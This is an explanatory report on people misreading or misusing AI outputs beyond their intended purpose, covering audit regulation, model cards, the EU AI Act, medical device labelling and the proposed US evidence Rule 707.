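The FRC's March guidance has 18 pages on controls against deficient output, but only one on controls against misuse. On that page, the FRC recommends review by other members of the audit team and education on what an output covers and how staff should respond to it under the firm's methodology. It adds that this education may be easier if the firm has a fairly focused set of use cases. To prevent misinterpretation, it suggests building tools that explain their outputs and refer to the information they used.

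Some of the controls against deficient output also affect misuse, though often only indirectly:

| Control | Effect on deficient output | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by use case | The firm tests the tool on the actual task | Defines the scope, which helps only if staff know it |
| Prewritten prompts | Specialists write and test the wording | Prevent new questions, but not misreadings of the answer |
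| Criteria for using the tool | Exclude audits on which the tool may do badly | Do not limit what the auditor concludes |
| Visible risk indicators | Help a reviewer to trace mistakes | Help the auditor to choose relevant tests |
| Staff education | Teaches staff to spot known errors | Teaches staff what the output covers |
| Review | Compares the output with its sources | Can compare the conclusion with the output |

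Review needs particular care because checking the lease summary against the contracts would not reveal the auditor's unsupported conclusion about provisions. If a firm tells reviewers only to "check the AI output", they will probably just compare the summary with the contracts.

### What goes on the audit file

A reviewer can compare a conclusion with the output behind it only if the team has recorded both. The documentation guidance in the FRC's June 2025 publication divides records between the audit file, which covers one audit, and the firm's central records. For AI tools that auditors use to assess risk or obtain evidence, the division is roughly as follows:

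| Subject | On the audit file | Kept centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A brief description of the tool and the objective of using it | What the tool does and the type of technology behind it |
| Suitability | How the audit meets the criteria for using the tool, and how the team ensured that the input data were complete and accurate | The criteria themselves |
| Approval | Evidence of approval for this audit, unless the approval covers every audit | How the firm developed, tested and governs the tool |
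| Operation | The version, any settings the team changed, and the data or prompts it entered | The dates on which the firm approved and retired each version |
| Results | How the team used the outputs to reach a judgement or plan further work | Training and guidance on interpreting the outputs |

The firm's central records also cover how it made the tool's behaviour understandable enough for its intended use. The firm can keep more of a tool's documentation centrally when more audits use it, but a tool built for one client needs more documentation in that client's audit file.

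The FRC does not want teams to document everything, because doing so takes time away from work that does more for audit quality. For example, a team that checks all of a research tool's outputs against the cited sources may reasonably record less about the tool. The guidance is not prescriptive, and the FRC still assesses firms only against the existing standards.

The audit file may not need to mention software that drafts working papers or answers questions about the firm's methodology. It should do so if an experienced auditor would need the information to understand the basis for the audit report or significant matters that arose in the audit. This is sensible for most drafting help, but it could leave some misuse unrecorded. For example, if an auditor misreads a chatbot's general answer about methodology as permission to skip a test, a reviewer may notice the missing test but have no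 record of what led to it.

### What firms monitor

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certified their automated tools. It found that none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Their monitoring was mostly limited to counting how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes.

Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in their certification templates. Others said they gave staff this information in training and guidance, but firms typically provided formal training only for global tools that they expected to use in many audits. Firms also generally relied on the person responsible for a tool to notice when it needed recertifying. Two firms asked these people for formal confirmation every year, and one required every tool to be recertified at least every three years.

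The findings describe practices in 2024 and cover all automated tools, many of which don't use AI. At the time, firms used generative AI only for assistance such as chatbots, not to assess risk or obtain audit evidence. The firms may have improved their monitoring since then.

In Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025), Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, called the impact of AI on audit quality "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of its tools and aimed to have every auditor use AI on every engagement. The impact is hard to measure, but adoption figures are no substitute, because the misread lease summary would count as one more use of the tool.

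A firm could measure misuse more directly by randomly sampling conclusions that relied on an AI output. Independent reviewers would compare each conclusion with the output and count how many claimed more than the output supported. If they checked 200 conclusions and found none that did, the firm could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.5%.

The FRC's March 2026 guidance also suggests monitoring a tool's patterns of failure and its effect on audit quality. *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems* (Umesh, 2026) describes a newer FRC paper on designing monitoring procedures, including when to carry them out and which population to cover. The FRC paper is about audit quality in general, so firms will have to work out for themselves how to look for misuse of AI outputs.

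### Narrow uses and the limits of training

The FRC acknowledges that restricting a tool to a few uses makes it less valuable. Even a large library of prompts can't match the variety of questions that audit teams could write themselves. A team with an unusual contract may have to spend hours on work that a chatbot could do in minutes, because nobody has approved that use.

Banning a use can also make an audit worse. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output if the AI procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. In the invented example, the tool missed ten risky contracts, but a random sample of the same size would miss 45. This is a good argument for testing and approving more uses, but it doesn't justify relying on an untested one, since the firm would not know which method missed more.

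Training is the more doubtful part of the FRC's approach. *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) is a commentary from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. In it, Daniel Clark, chair of ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, calls misuse particularly tricky and points out that staff have to learn judgement and scepticism as well as how to use the software. Clark was also disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance actually mentions it in several places but never explains which strategies for avoiding it are effective.

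The evidence that training works is limited, so a firm should at least check what its staff have learned. After a course on the contract tool, for example, it could show them the results for 1,000 contracts and ask what they would conclude about the 900 without a flag. Their answers would show whether they still have the misunderstanding that the FRC expects training to prevent.

Small firms have fewer options. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, says in the same commentary that small firms lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists described in the guidance and rely heavily on outside providers. Clark adds that most AI tools in audit are features of existing products, and would have liked more advice on dealing with vendors. A small firm may be unable to rewrite a vendor's prompts or make the product show its risk indicators, so it has to rely more on training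 and review. The FRC's documentation guidance lets firms use independent assurance when a vendor won't disclose how a tool works, but the FRC expects firms to record when a bought-in tool is appropriate to use, as they would for their own tools.

### The accountancy bodies' draft statement

The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five professional bodies in the UK and Ireland, has drafted advice for individual accountants. Its *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that accountants remain responsible for work they do with AI. It advises them never to take an output at face value and to verify its accuracy against authoritative sources. They should also be able to explain to clients any material limitations of a tool or its outputs, and press vendors for *model cards*, short documents about a model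 and its risks.

Verifying accuracy would not have helped the lease auditor, because the summary was already accurate. The draft's list of common risks includes invented facts, biased models and automation bias, but not misreading a correct output. The international ethics code on which CCAB based the draft is more useful here. According to CCAB's *AI Hub*, the code requires accountants to have an inquiring mind, which includes considering whether information is relevant and sufficient. An auditor who asked whether a summary of leases was sufficient evidence about provisions would probably have noticed the mistake.

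CCAB's ethics group used AI to write the draft. It gave several AI tools an initial version, an earlier statement as a template and links to professional guidance, then combined and edited the results. CCAB disclosed this and said it hoped using AI for a statement about AI would start a discussion.

*AI-related risks in audit*, an article by two lawyers for ACCA, one of the five bodies, strongly encouraged members to respond to the consultation. CCAB does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so accountants should not cite the draft as settled guidance. However, the codes of ethics of all five bodies, which derive from the international code, already apply to work done with AI.

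## Does documenting the intended purpose prevent misuse?

Documenting a tool's purpose may not prevent misuse, because a user can read a clear warning and still go ahead, like the trial judge who cited COMPAS scores when sentencing Loomis. Accountants who ask vendors for model cards hope to learn what a tool is for before they rely on it, and lawmakers and medical regulators hope instructions and labels will serve the same purpose. Researchers have mostly counted how many tools come with such statements and have rarely measured whether people act on them.

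### What belongs on a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a document of one or two pages with each model. Its section on intended use has three fields:

- *Primary intended uses* are the tasks the developers had in mind, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest.
- *Primary intended users* might be hobbyists or businesses, for example.
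- *Out-of-scope uses* cover settings in which people might wrongly try the model, and other technology they might confuse it with. One of the paper's examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

The out-of-scope field is most useful for preventing honest mistakes. An auditor who reads that a tool "summarises leases in contracts" may still expect a summary of the whole contract, but this is less likely if the next line is "does not search for other obligations". Other sections of the card report how well the model works for different groups of people, which helps users see whether the test results apply to them.

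*What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) includes a good short statement of purpose for a chatbot that describes footballers' skills. Its makers intended it for education and ruled out professional scouting, partly because the data were old but mainly because the tool could do too little. Giving the reasons is useful because a scout thinking of adding this season's data can see that this would not fix the main problem.

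Model cards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a website's rules require them. Mitchell and colleagues also let developers define intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like.

### How many developers fill them in?

Early model cards seldom covered improper uses. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of 74,970 models had a card, though these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, while 17% had a section on limitations. Among the cards with a section on uses, 58% described what the model was for and 8% described improper uses.

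Newer counts vary widely, largely because researchers sampled different models and looked for different things. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found that roughly 60% of 100 cards listed out-of-scope uses. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found risk sections in 64,116 of nearly half a million cards, or about 13%. Popular models tend to have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face scored higher for card quality than the 1,000 least downloaded.

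Software may also have trouble finding usage information that exists. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to turn the public information about 97,940 models into machine-readable records. The records contained all the required fields, but information on limitations and responsible use was often thin or missing. The tool may have missed some of this information because developers label it in many different ways. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings. A company could not rely on such records to block unsuitable models automatically.

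Language models can write the missing cards, though often with errors. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer gave a language model the files and papers for 48 models and compared the cards it wrote with the originals. Of the new cards, 54% were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The new cards resembled the originals least in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

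The quality depended heavily on whether the model had an accompanying paper. The researchers also chose popular models with long cards, so the method may work less well on obscure models, which need it most. If the developers never considered whether their model suited medical use, a language model has no decision to find. A warning it generates about medical use may be sensible, but it is a guess about the developers' purpose.

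Liang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of better model cards by writing them for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch, but there was no clear effect in the other. Downloads are a poor measure of proper use, however, because a good list of out-of-scope uses should persuade some people not to download the model.

### Purpose in the EU AI Act

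The European Union's AI Act gives the stated purpose legal consequences. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in advertising and sales statements as well as in instructions and technical documents, so a company that advertises a tool for hiring can't easily avoid responsibility by ruling out hiring in the manual.

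*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Mistaking a lease summary for a full contract summary would fit this definition, since the FRC has already predicted it. However, the strictest rules probably would not cover the lease tool, because they apply to *high-risk* systems, such as many used in hiring, exams and policing.

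The provider of a high-risk system has to consider foreseeable misuse when it manages risks. It must also supply *instructions for use* that cover

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that users can expect;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- information that helps users interpret the output, where applicable.

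The *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system in its work, must take measures to follow these instructions.

A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose. Suppose a company buys a chatbot for drafting letters, then starts using it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so under Article 25 the company takes on a provider's duties for that system. These include managing its risks, documenting it and showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The chatbot's maker generally has to help by sharing information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

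Article 25 does not cover every off-purpose use. A manager might use an approved hiring tool as instructed, then mistake its score for a prediction of how long someone will stay in the job. The company would still be a deployer, and the instructions' explanation of the score would help only if the manager knew it.

Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act's original bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marking to their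 output. Such marking can show that software generated a picture or text, but not which conclusions the output supports.

### Medical devices and off-label use

Medical device rules connect a stated purpose more closely to evidence. In the United States, a maker seeking authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states the device's *indications for use*, meaning the condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. The FDA reviews the evidence for those indications.

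Suppose the FDA has authorised software to flag suspected collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The software's test results are evidence of how well it detects collapsed lungs in adults. A doctor who uses it on a child is applying those results to patients they don't cover. A doctor who assumes that an unflagged X-ray is normal is also going beyond the results, because the software may not look for pneumonia or tumours at all. A doctor can make this second mistake even when the patient is an adult and the software is used exactly as its label describes.

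Using the software on the child is *off-label*, but may still be lawful. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate doctor–patient relationship, although they remain responsible for the quality of care. This freedom matters because makers often don't run trials in children or for rare diseases, and a doctor may have good evidence from elsewhere. An off-label use isn't necessarily a mistake, then, but it needs its own justification.

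Some software that advises doctors is exempt from US device regulation. To qualify, its maker must intend it to

- work without analysing medical images or signals from tests and sensors;
- display or analyse medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
- support health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

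The X-ray software fails the first condition. The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, is not legally binding but explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Under the revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

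The last condition on the list is about what professionals *can* review, but they may not actually review it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. A maker can design software for independent review and still sell it to a hospital where nobody has time to do it.

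### Australia's advice to clinicians

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) addresses the clinicians who use AI tools, whereas labels and exemptions mostly concern the makers. It advises clinicians to understand a tool's intended use, read the instructions and review the evidence that it works before using it. They should also ask the developer about the training data and whether the tool suits local patients. If the evidence doesn't satisfy them, they should reconsider using the tool, in consultation with their organisation.

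The guide's best advice is about what happens after a clinic buys a tool, when software updates can make its scope "creep" and clinicians may not hear about the change. For example, an AI scribe, which writes up consultations, becomes a medical device subject to regulation if an update makes it add recommended tests or treatments to its summaries. A doctor may notice that the notes have become more helpful without realising that the product no longer matches the intended purpose they checked when the clinic bought it.

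The guide is advisory, though it includes duties that clinicians already have by law. Following it is demanding for a doctor in a small practice, who may have no one to help evaluate a developer's evidence. The recommendation to use only tools that an organisation has authorised or supplied is more practical in a hospital, where specialists can evaluate each tool once for everyone.

### What 1,901 incidents can show

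Records of past harm might show how often people use AI outside its purpose. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare such records with company documents, in this case the risk disclosures that companies make to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

1. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026.
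2. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved.
3. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.
4. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings before and after, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

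In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose the risk type before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed 67% of *system failures*, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of *social system harms*, such as disinformation. This suggests that companies disclose harms mainly when they expect to bear some of the cost.

The researchers also had the incidents labelled by whether the harm arose within the system's intended purpose or through misuse, using the AI Act's definitions. The paper doesn't give totals for either label. The nearest figure is for a broader risk category, "malicious actors and misuse", which accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but 8% of the 1,901. The share falls partly because many records in this category don't name a company, so the researchers couldn't match them to any filings.

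Neither percentage measures good-faith reliance on a tool outside its purpose. The category mostly covers deliberate abuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and propaganda. The separate misuse label also includes attackers and fraudsters, so even a published total would have counted scammers together with people who made honest mistakes, such as a confused auditor.

The auditor's mistake might not count as misuse. Under the study's rules, harm is within purpose if someone used the system for what it is evidently for. The auditor used the lease tool to summarise leases and went wrong only afterwards, so a coder could reasonably choose "within purpose". A wrongful arrest after a face search might get the same label, because the police used the software to look for similar faces. Honest mistakes could be in either group, and many never reach a database because these databases rely heavily on news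 coverage.

The study does show that the text of a written warning may change little after something goes wrong. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. The passage on that risk stayed the same in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% the changes added nothing about the risk. Companies write these passages for investors, so this is weak evidence about user manuals.

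### Unread warnings

The simplest objection to documentation is that it often doesn't reach the person who makes the mistake. A developer or buyer may read a model card, but the auditor often sees only a finished product with the firm's logo on it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of tools come with a statement that rules out a particular mistake, 20% of users read it, and half of the readers who would have made the mistake avoid it. The statements would prevent 6% of the mistakes (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). Adding a statement to every tool would raise this to 10%, while putting the existing statements next to the output, so that 80% of users read them, would raise it to 24%. Documenting more tools may therefore prevent fewer mistakes than moving the existing statements to where users will see them.

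Shorter documents also help. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report in a study of 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Developers gave the card an average usability score of 67 and the report 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions, so a buyer may need the report even if the card suits a daily user. The study asked participants to read a document, but busy professionals may not bother to read one at work.

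Even people who read a warning may ignore it or work around it, as some police officers have done with policies that allow face search matches to be used only as leads.

### Disclaimers and broad purposes

Critics also worry that a maker can use a disclaimer to shift the blame to users. A company can sell a chatbot to hospitals, rule out "medical decisions" in its terms, and blame the doctor when something goes wrong. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office took a similar position on Robert Dillon's arrest.

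Sometimes the user is to blame for misuse. A disclaimer is fair if it is specific, the user sees it in time, and the product is still useful to someone who follows it. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot to draft appointment letters can easily follow a disclaimer against using it for medical decisions. If the vendor advertised the chatbot as a "diagnostic assistant", the disclaimer contradicts the advertised use, and the hospital can't follow both. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose helps here because it covers the provider's sales material.

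Makers also have a reason to describe a purpose broadly, since a tool that "supports professionals in their work with documents" appeals to more buyers than one that finds leases. An auditor could use such a tool for almost anything without going outside its stated purpose. *Building Trust* (2024) points out that a statement of intended use normally covers who should use a model and what for, but not how. It suggests adding this and giving more detail about what is out of scope. A buyer can check whether a statement rules out at least one tempting conclusion. If it doesn't, the maker may not have thought about how people will misread the output.

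A broad statement of purpose is sometimes accurate, because a general chatbot can help with thousands of tasks. Its maker can't list every conclusion that its answers don't support. An organisation that deploys the chatbot for a particular task can write a much narrower statement for its own staff, and is usually better placed to test it.

### Who benefits from a stated purpose?

Documentation is more useful to people whose job is to compare a tool's purpose with its use. A hospital choosing between two products can use it to reject one that hasn't been tested on children, before any child is put at risk. If neither product's documentation covers children, the hospital can ask the makers, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

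Reviewers need a stated purpose to know what they are reviewing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for outsiders to assess a system by interviewing people involved with it, from managers to those it affects. The assessors compare what they learn with a table of good practice and recommend improvements. The researchers tried this on a tool that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance, with encouraging early results. Such interviews could reveal that staff use a tool for something its makers never intended, which an assessor who read only the documents would miss.

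Courts can also use a statement of a tool's purpose, even if it failed to prevent a mistake. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on the stated purpose of COMPAS to justify limits on its use in sentencing.

Publishing information can change behaviour if someone can act on it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Unlike those records, a statement of purpose describes only an intention, not actual performance. A maker that also published how often users drew unsupported conclusions from its tool would give buyers something closer to a safety record.

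### A specimen statement

The statement below is for a fictional version of the lease tool, and its test results are invented. It is short enough for an auditor to read before each use, and the label in the last row appears on every summary.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tool | Lease Finder, version 2.1 |
| Purpose | To find and summarise lease clauses in a company's contracts, so that an auditor can check how the company accounts for its leases |
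| Users | Audit staff who have completed the firm's training on this tool |
| How to use it | Upload complete contracts as searchable text. Read each cited clause before relying on its summary. |
| Test results | We tested the tool on 500 English-language contracts from UK retailers and manufacturers. They contained 240 leases, and the tool found 233 (97%). |
| Not tested on | Scanned documents, contracts in other languages, construction contracts |
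| Conclusion the output supports | "These contracts contain at least the leases listed here", once you have read the cited clauses |
| Conclusions the output does not support | "There are no other leases." The tool missed 7 of the 240 in our test.<br>"No contract calls for a provision." The tool does not search for such obligations.<br>"The company has accounted for its leases correctly." The tool does not examine the accounts.<br>"Nobody needs to read the contracts." The summary leaves out everything except leases. |
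| If you need one of those conclusions | Carry out the usual audit procedures, or ask the technical team whether the firm has approved another tool for the task. |
| When we test again | After any change to the model or its prompts, and before we approve a new use |
| Label on every summary | "Lease clauses only. This tool did not look for other obligations." |

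## How should a court decide whether an output fits the question?

A judge can keep an AI output out of a trial if it does not support the conclusion a party wants the jury to draw. In US federal courts, the main test for specialised evidence is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not,

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one;
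- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The first requirement includes what lawyers call *fit*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court explained that a method may be scientifically valid for one purpose but not for another. In the Court's example, knowledge of the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but normally not whether someone behaved irrationally that night. For the same reason, a lease summary would fail as evidence about clean-up costs.

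### The witness who pressed the button

Rule 702 applies when an expert uses software to reach an opinion, but it may not apply when a party offers the output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Facial recognition results could be presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party may not even need a witness if it submits a written certificate that the output is authentic.

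Authenticity is much easier to prove than reliability. To prove authenticity, the party offering the output only needs enough evidence for a jury to find that the output is what the party says it is. A certificate could therefore show that a similarity score of 93% came from the software without showing what 93% means.

In an abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. The title of Bellin's article indicates that he looks for a solution in hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

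The gap concerns analysis more than stored data. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that an exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert. But an AI tool used to infer the owner's main contacts from those contents is doing work that an expert would normally do.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap and published it for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) lists some outputs the rule might cover, including an analysis of whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright. The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 after reading the comments.

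| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would need an expert if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Requirements | The four in Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same four, written out |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
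| Notice | Mentioned only in the committee's explanatory note | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Exemption in the rule's text | Simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The definition covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", which arguably includes a thermostat. This breadth matters less than it might, because the rule applies only to evidence that would need an expert if a human witness gave it.

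In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests, instead of an expert. Even when an expert is necessary, the expert only has to satisfy the judge. The party could then show the output to the jury with nobody there to cross-examine. The committee therefore suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

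Such general warnings did little to help clinicians reading X-rays. A judge could give a more specific warning, for example that a score measures how alike two pictures look, not whether one artist copied the other.

### What a judge would consider

In its draft note, the committee lists several problems with AI evidence, starting with "using the process for purposes that were not intended (function creep)". But the factors it then says a judge would usually consider do not include the software's intended purpose. The closest factor is whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand".

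That is probably the better test, since a stated purpose can be narrower or broader than the evidence behind it.

Suppose a museum has software that ranks pictures by how alike they look, so that curators can find related works. A painter sues a poster company for copying her picture of a lighthouse. Her lawyer's assistant runs the painting and the poster through the software, gets a similarity score of 0.92 out of 1, and offers to testify about it. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

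| Factor in the draft note | What the painter can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable inputs and training data | The makers trained the software on two million museum paintings | The training data included hardly any commercial posters |
| Validation in similar circumstances | The software agrees with people about which pictures look alike 94% of the time | Nobody has tested it on pictures known to be copies |
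| Records, and whether anyone can reproduce the result | A saved report that gives the software's version number | The assistant cropped the poster first and didn't keep the cropped image |
| Independent evaluation and access | A university has tested the rankings | The poster company can't get a licence to run its own tests |
| Information for the other side | The score | Whether colour, composition or subject matter produced it |

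The second factor weakens her case the most. The 94% figure is good evidence that the software finds pictures that look alike, but the painter has to prove copying. US copyright law allows an artist to make a similar picture independently, and two people who paint the same lighthouse from the same beach may well do so.

To find out what a high score says about copying, someone would have to test the software on pairs of pictures whose history is known. Suppose 90% of known copies score above 0.9. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many independent pictures do too:

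odds of copying after the score = odds before × (share of copies above 0.9) / (share of independent pictures above 0.9).

If the other evidence gives a 10% chance that the company copied the painting (odds of 1 to 9), the results are:

| Independent pictures used for comparison | Share scoring above 0.9 | Odds multiplied by | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random museum pictures | 0.1% | 900 | 99% |
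| Other pictures of the same lighthouse | 30% | 3 | 25% |

In this case, "sufficiently similar" circumstances mean other pictures of the same lighthouse. The painter's lawyer would prefer the first row, but most museum pictures don't show a lighthouse.

Calling an expert would not necessarily help. Even if the software's designer explained accurately how it ranks pictures, the score still wouldn't show copying. The judge would have to exclude the score under the first requirement, because it doesn't help the jury decide whether copying occurred, or under the fourth, because the method doesn't suit the facts. Alternatively, the judge could admit the score only as evidence of resemblance, though the jurors can compare the two pictures themselves.

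The committee also considered systems whose results nobody can explain. It expects judges to exclude most such results, but a party could overcome the problem by presenting both an expert who describes how the makers trained the system and studies that show a low error rate. The lighthouse example shows that the judge would also have to ask what counted as an error in those studies.

### Who wants the rule?

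The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. According to Furman, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department has opposed the proposal from the start. It cast the only vote against publishing the rule in 2025, and its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said in May 2026 that it would rather have no Rule 707. The department believes that the problem has not yet arisen in court and that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. It also worries that the rule would cover technologies that courts routinely accept but that contain some AI. Since the department prosecutes federal crimes, it would often have to meet the new requirements itself.

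Defence lawyers and civil liberties groups disagree about the timing. Owens said federal defenders already see this kind of evidence in their cases. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association also said parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The rule would burden defendants as well as prosecutors, because a defendant who wanted to use an AI analysis would ordinarily have to find an expert too.

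A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. This gives the department some support, but it doesn't refute the defenders, because facial recognition is not generative AI and a search for cases may miss evidence that nobody objected to.

The same witness wanted the committee to write separate standards for machines instead of using the terms for human expertise. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, resisted this because courts would then apply different tests to the same output depending on whether it was offered with an expert.

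Other critics found the published rule too broad, too lax or both. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, pointed out in *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. It also argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Some commenters feared that lawyers would treat the rule as a recognised way to use AI evidence without paying for an expert.

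Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, replied that a judge can already admit such evidence through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Roth is right that, formally, the published rule would have added a test. But a judge who now insists on an expert out of caution might have stopped doing so once a rule described how to admit the evidence without one. The redraft largely answers that objection by making an expert the norm.

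The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule to prevent parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

### Close to being shelved

The committee did not advance Rule 707 in May 2026. Members agreed that the redraft had changed enough to need another round of public comment, but they wanted to hear from technology experts and practising lawyers first. The federal judiciary's next batch of proposed rules, published in August, included only two evidence rules, 104 and 902 (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa, *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms*, 2026).

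The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for US courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Deepfakes are a different problem, because a forged video is not what the party says it is. The painter's score is a genuine output, so a rule against forgeries would not exclude it.

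Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project by early November, and cited concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee revives the rule, it will not take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

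Judges can ask the questions in the draft note before a rule is adopted. They can exclude irrelevant evidence, and under Rule 403 they can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value. But they have to notice the problem, or a lawyer has to point it out.

### Computer evidence in England and Wales

England and Wales has tried both a strict rule and a lenient one. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, partly because it was hard to apply to complex systems. Courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

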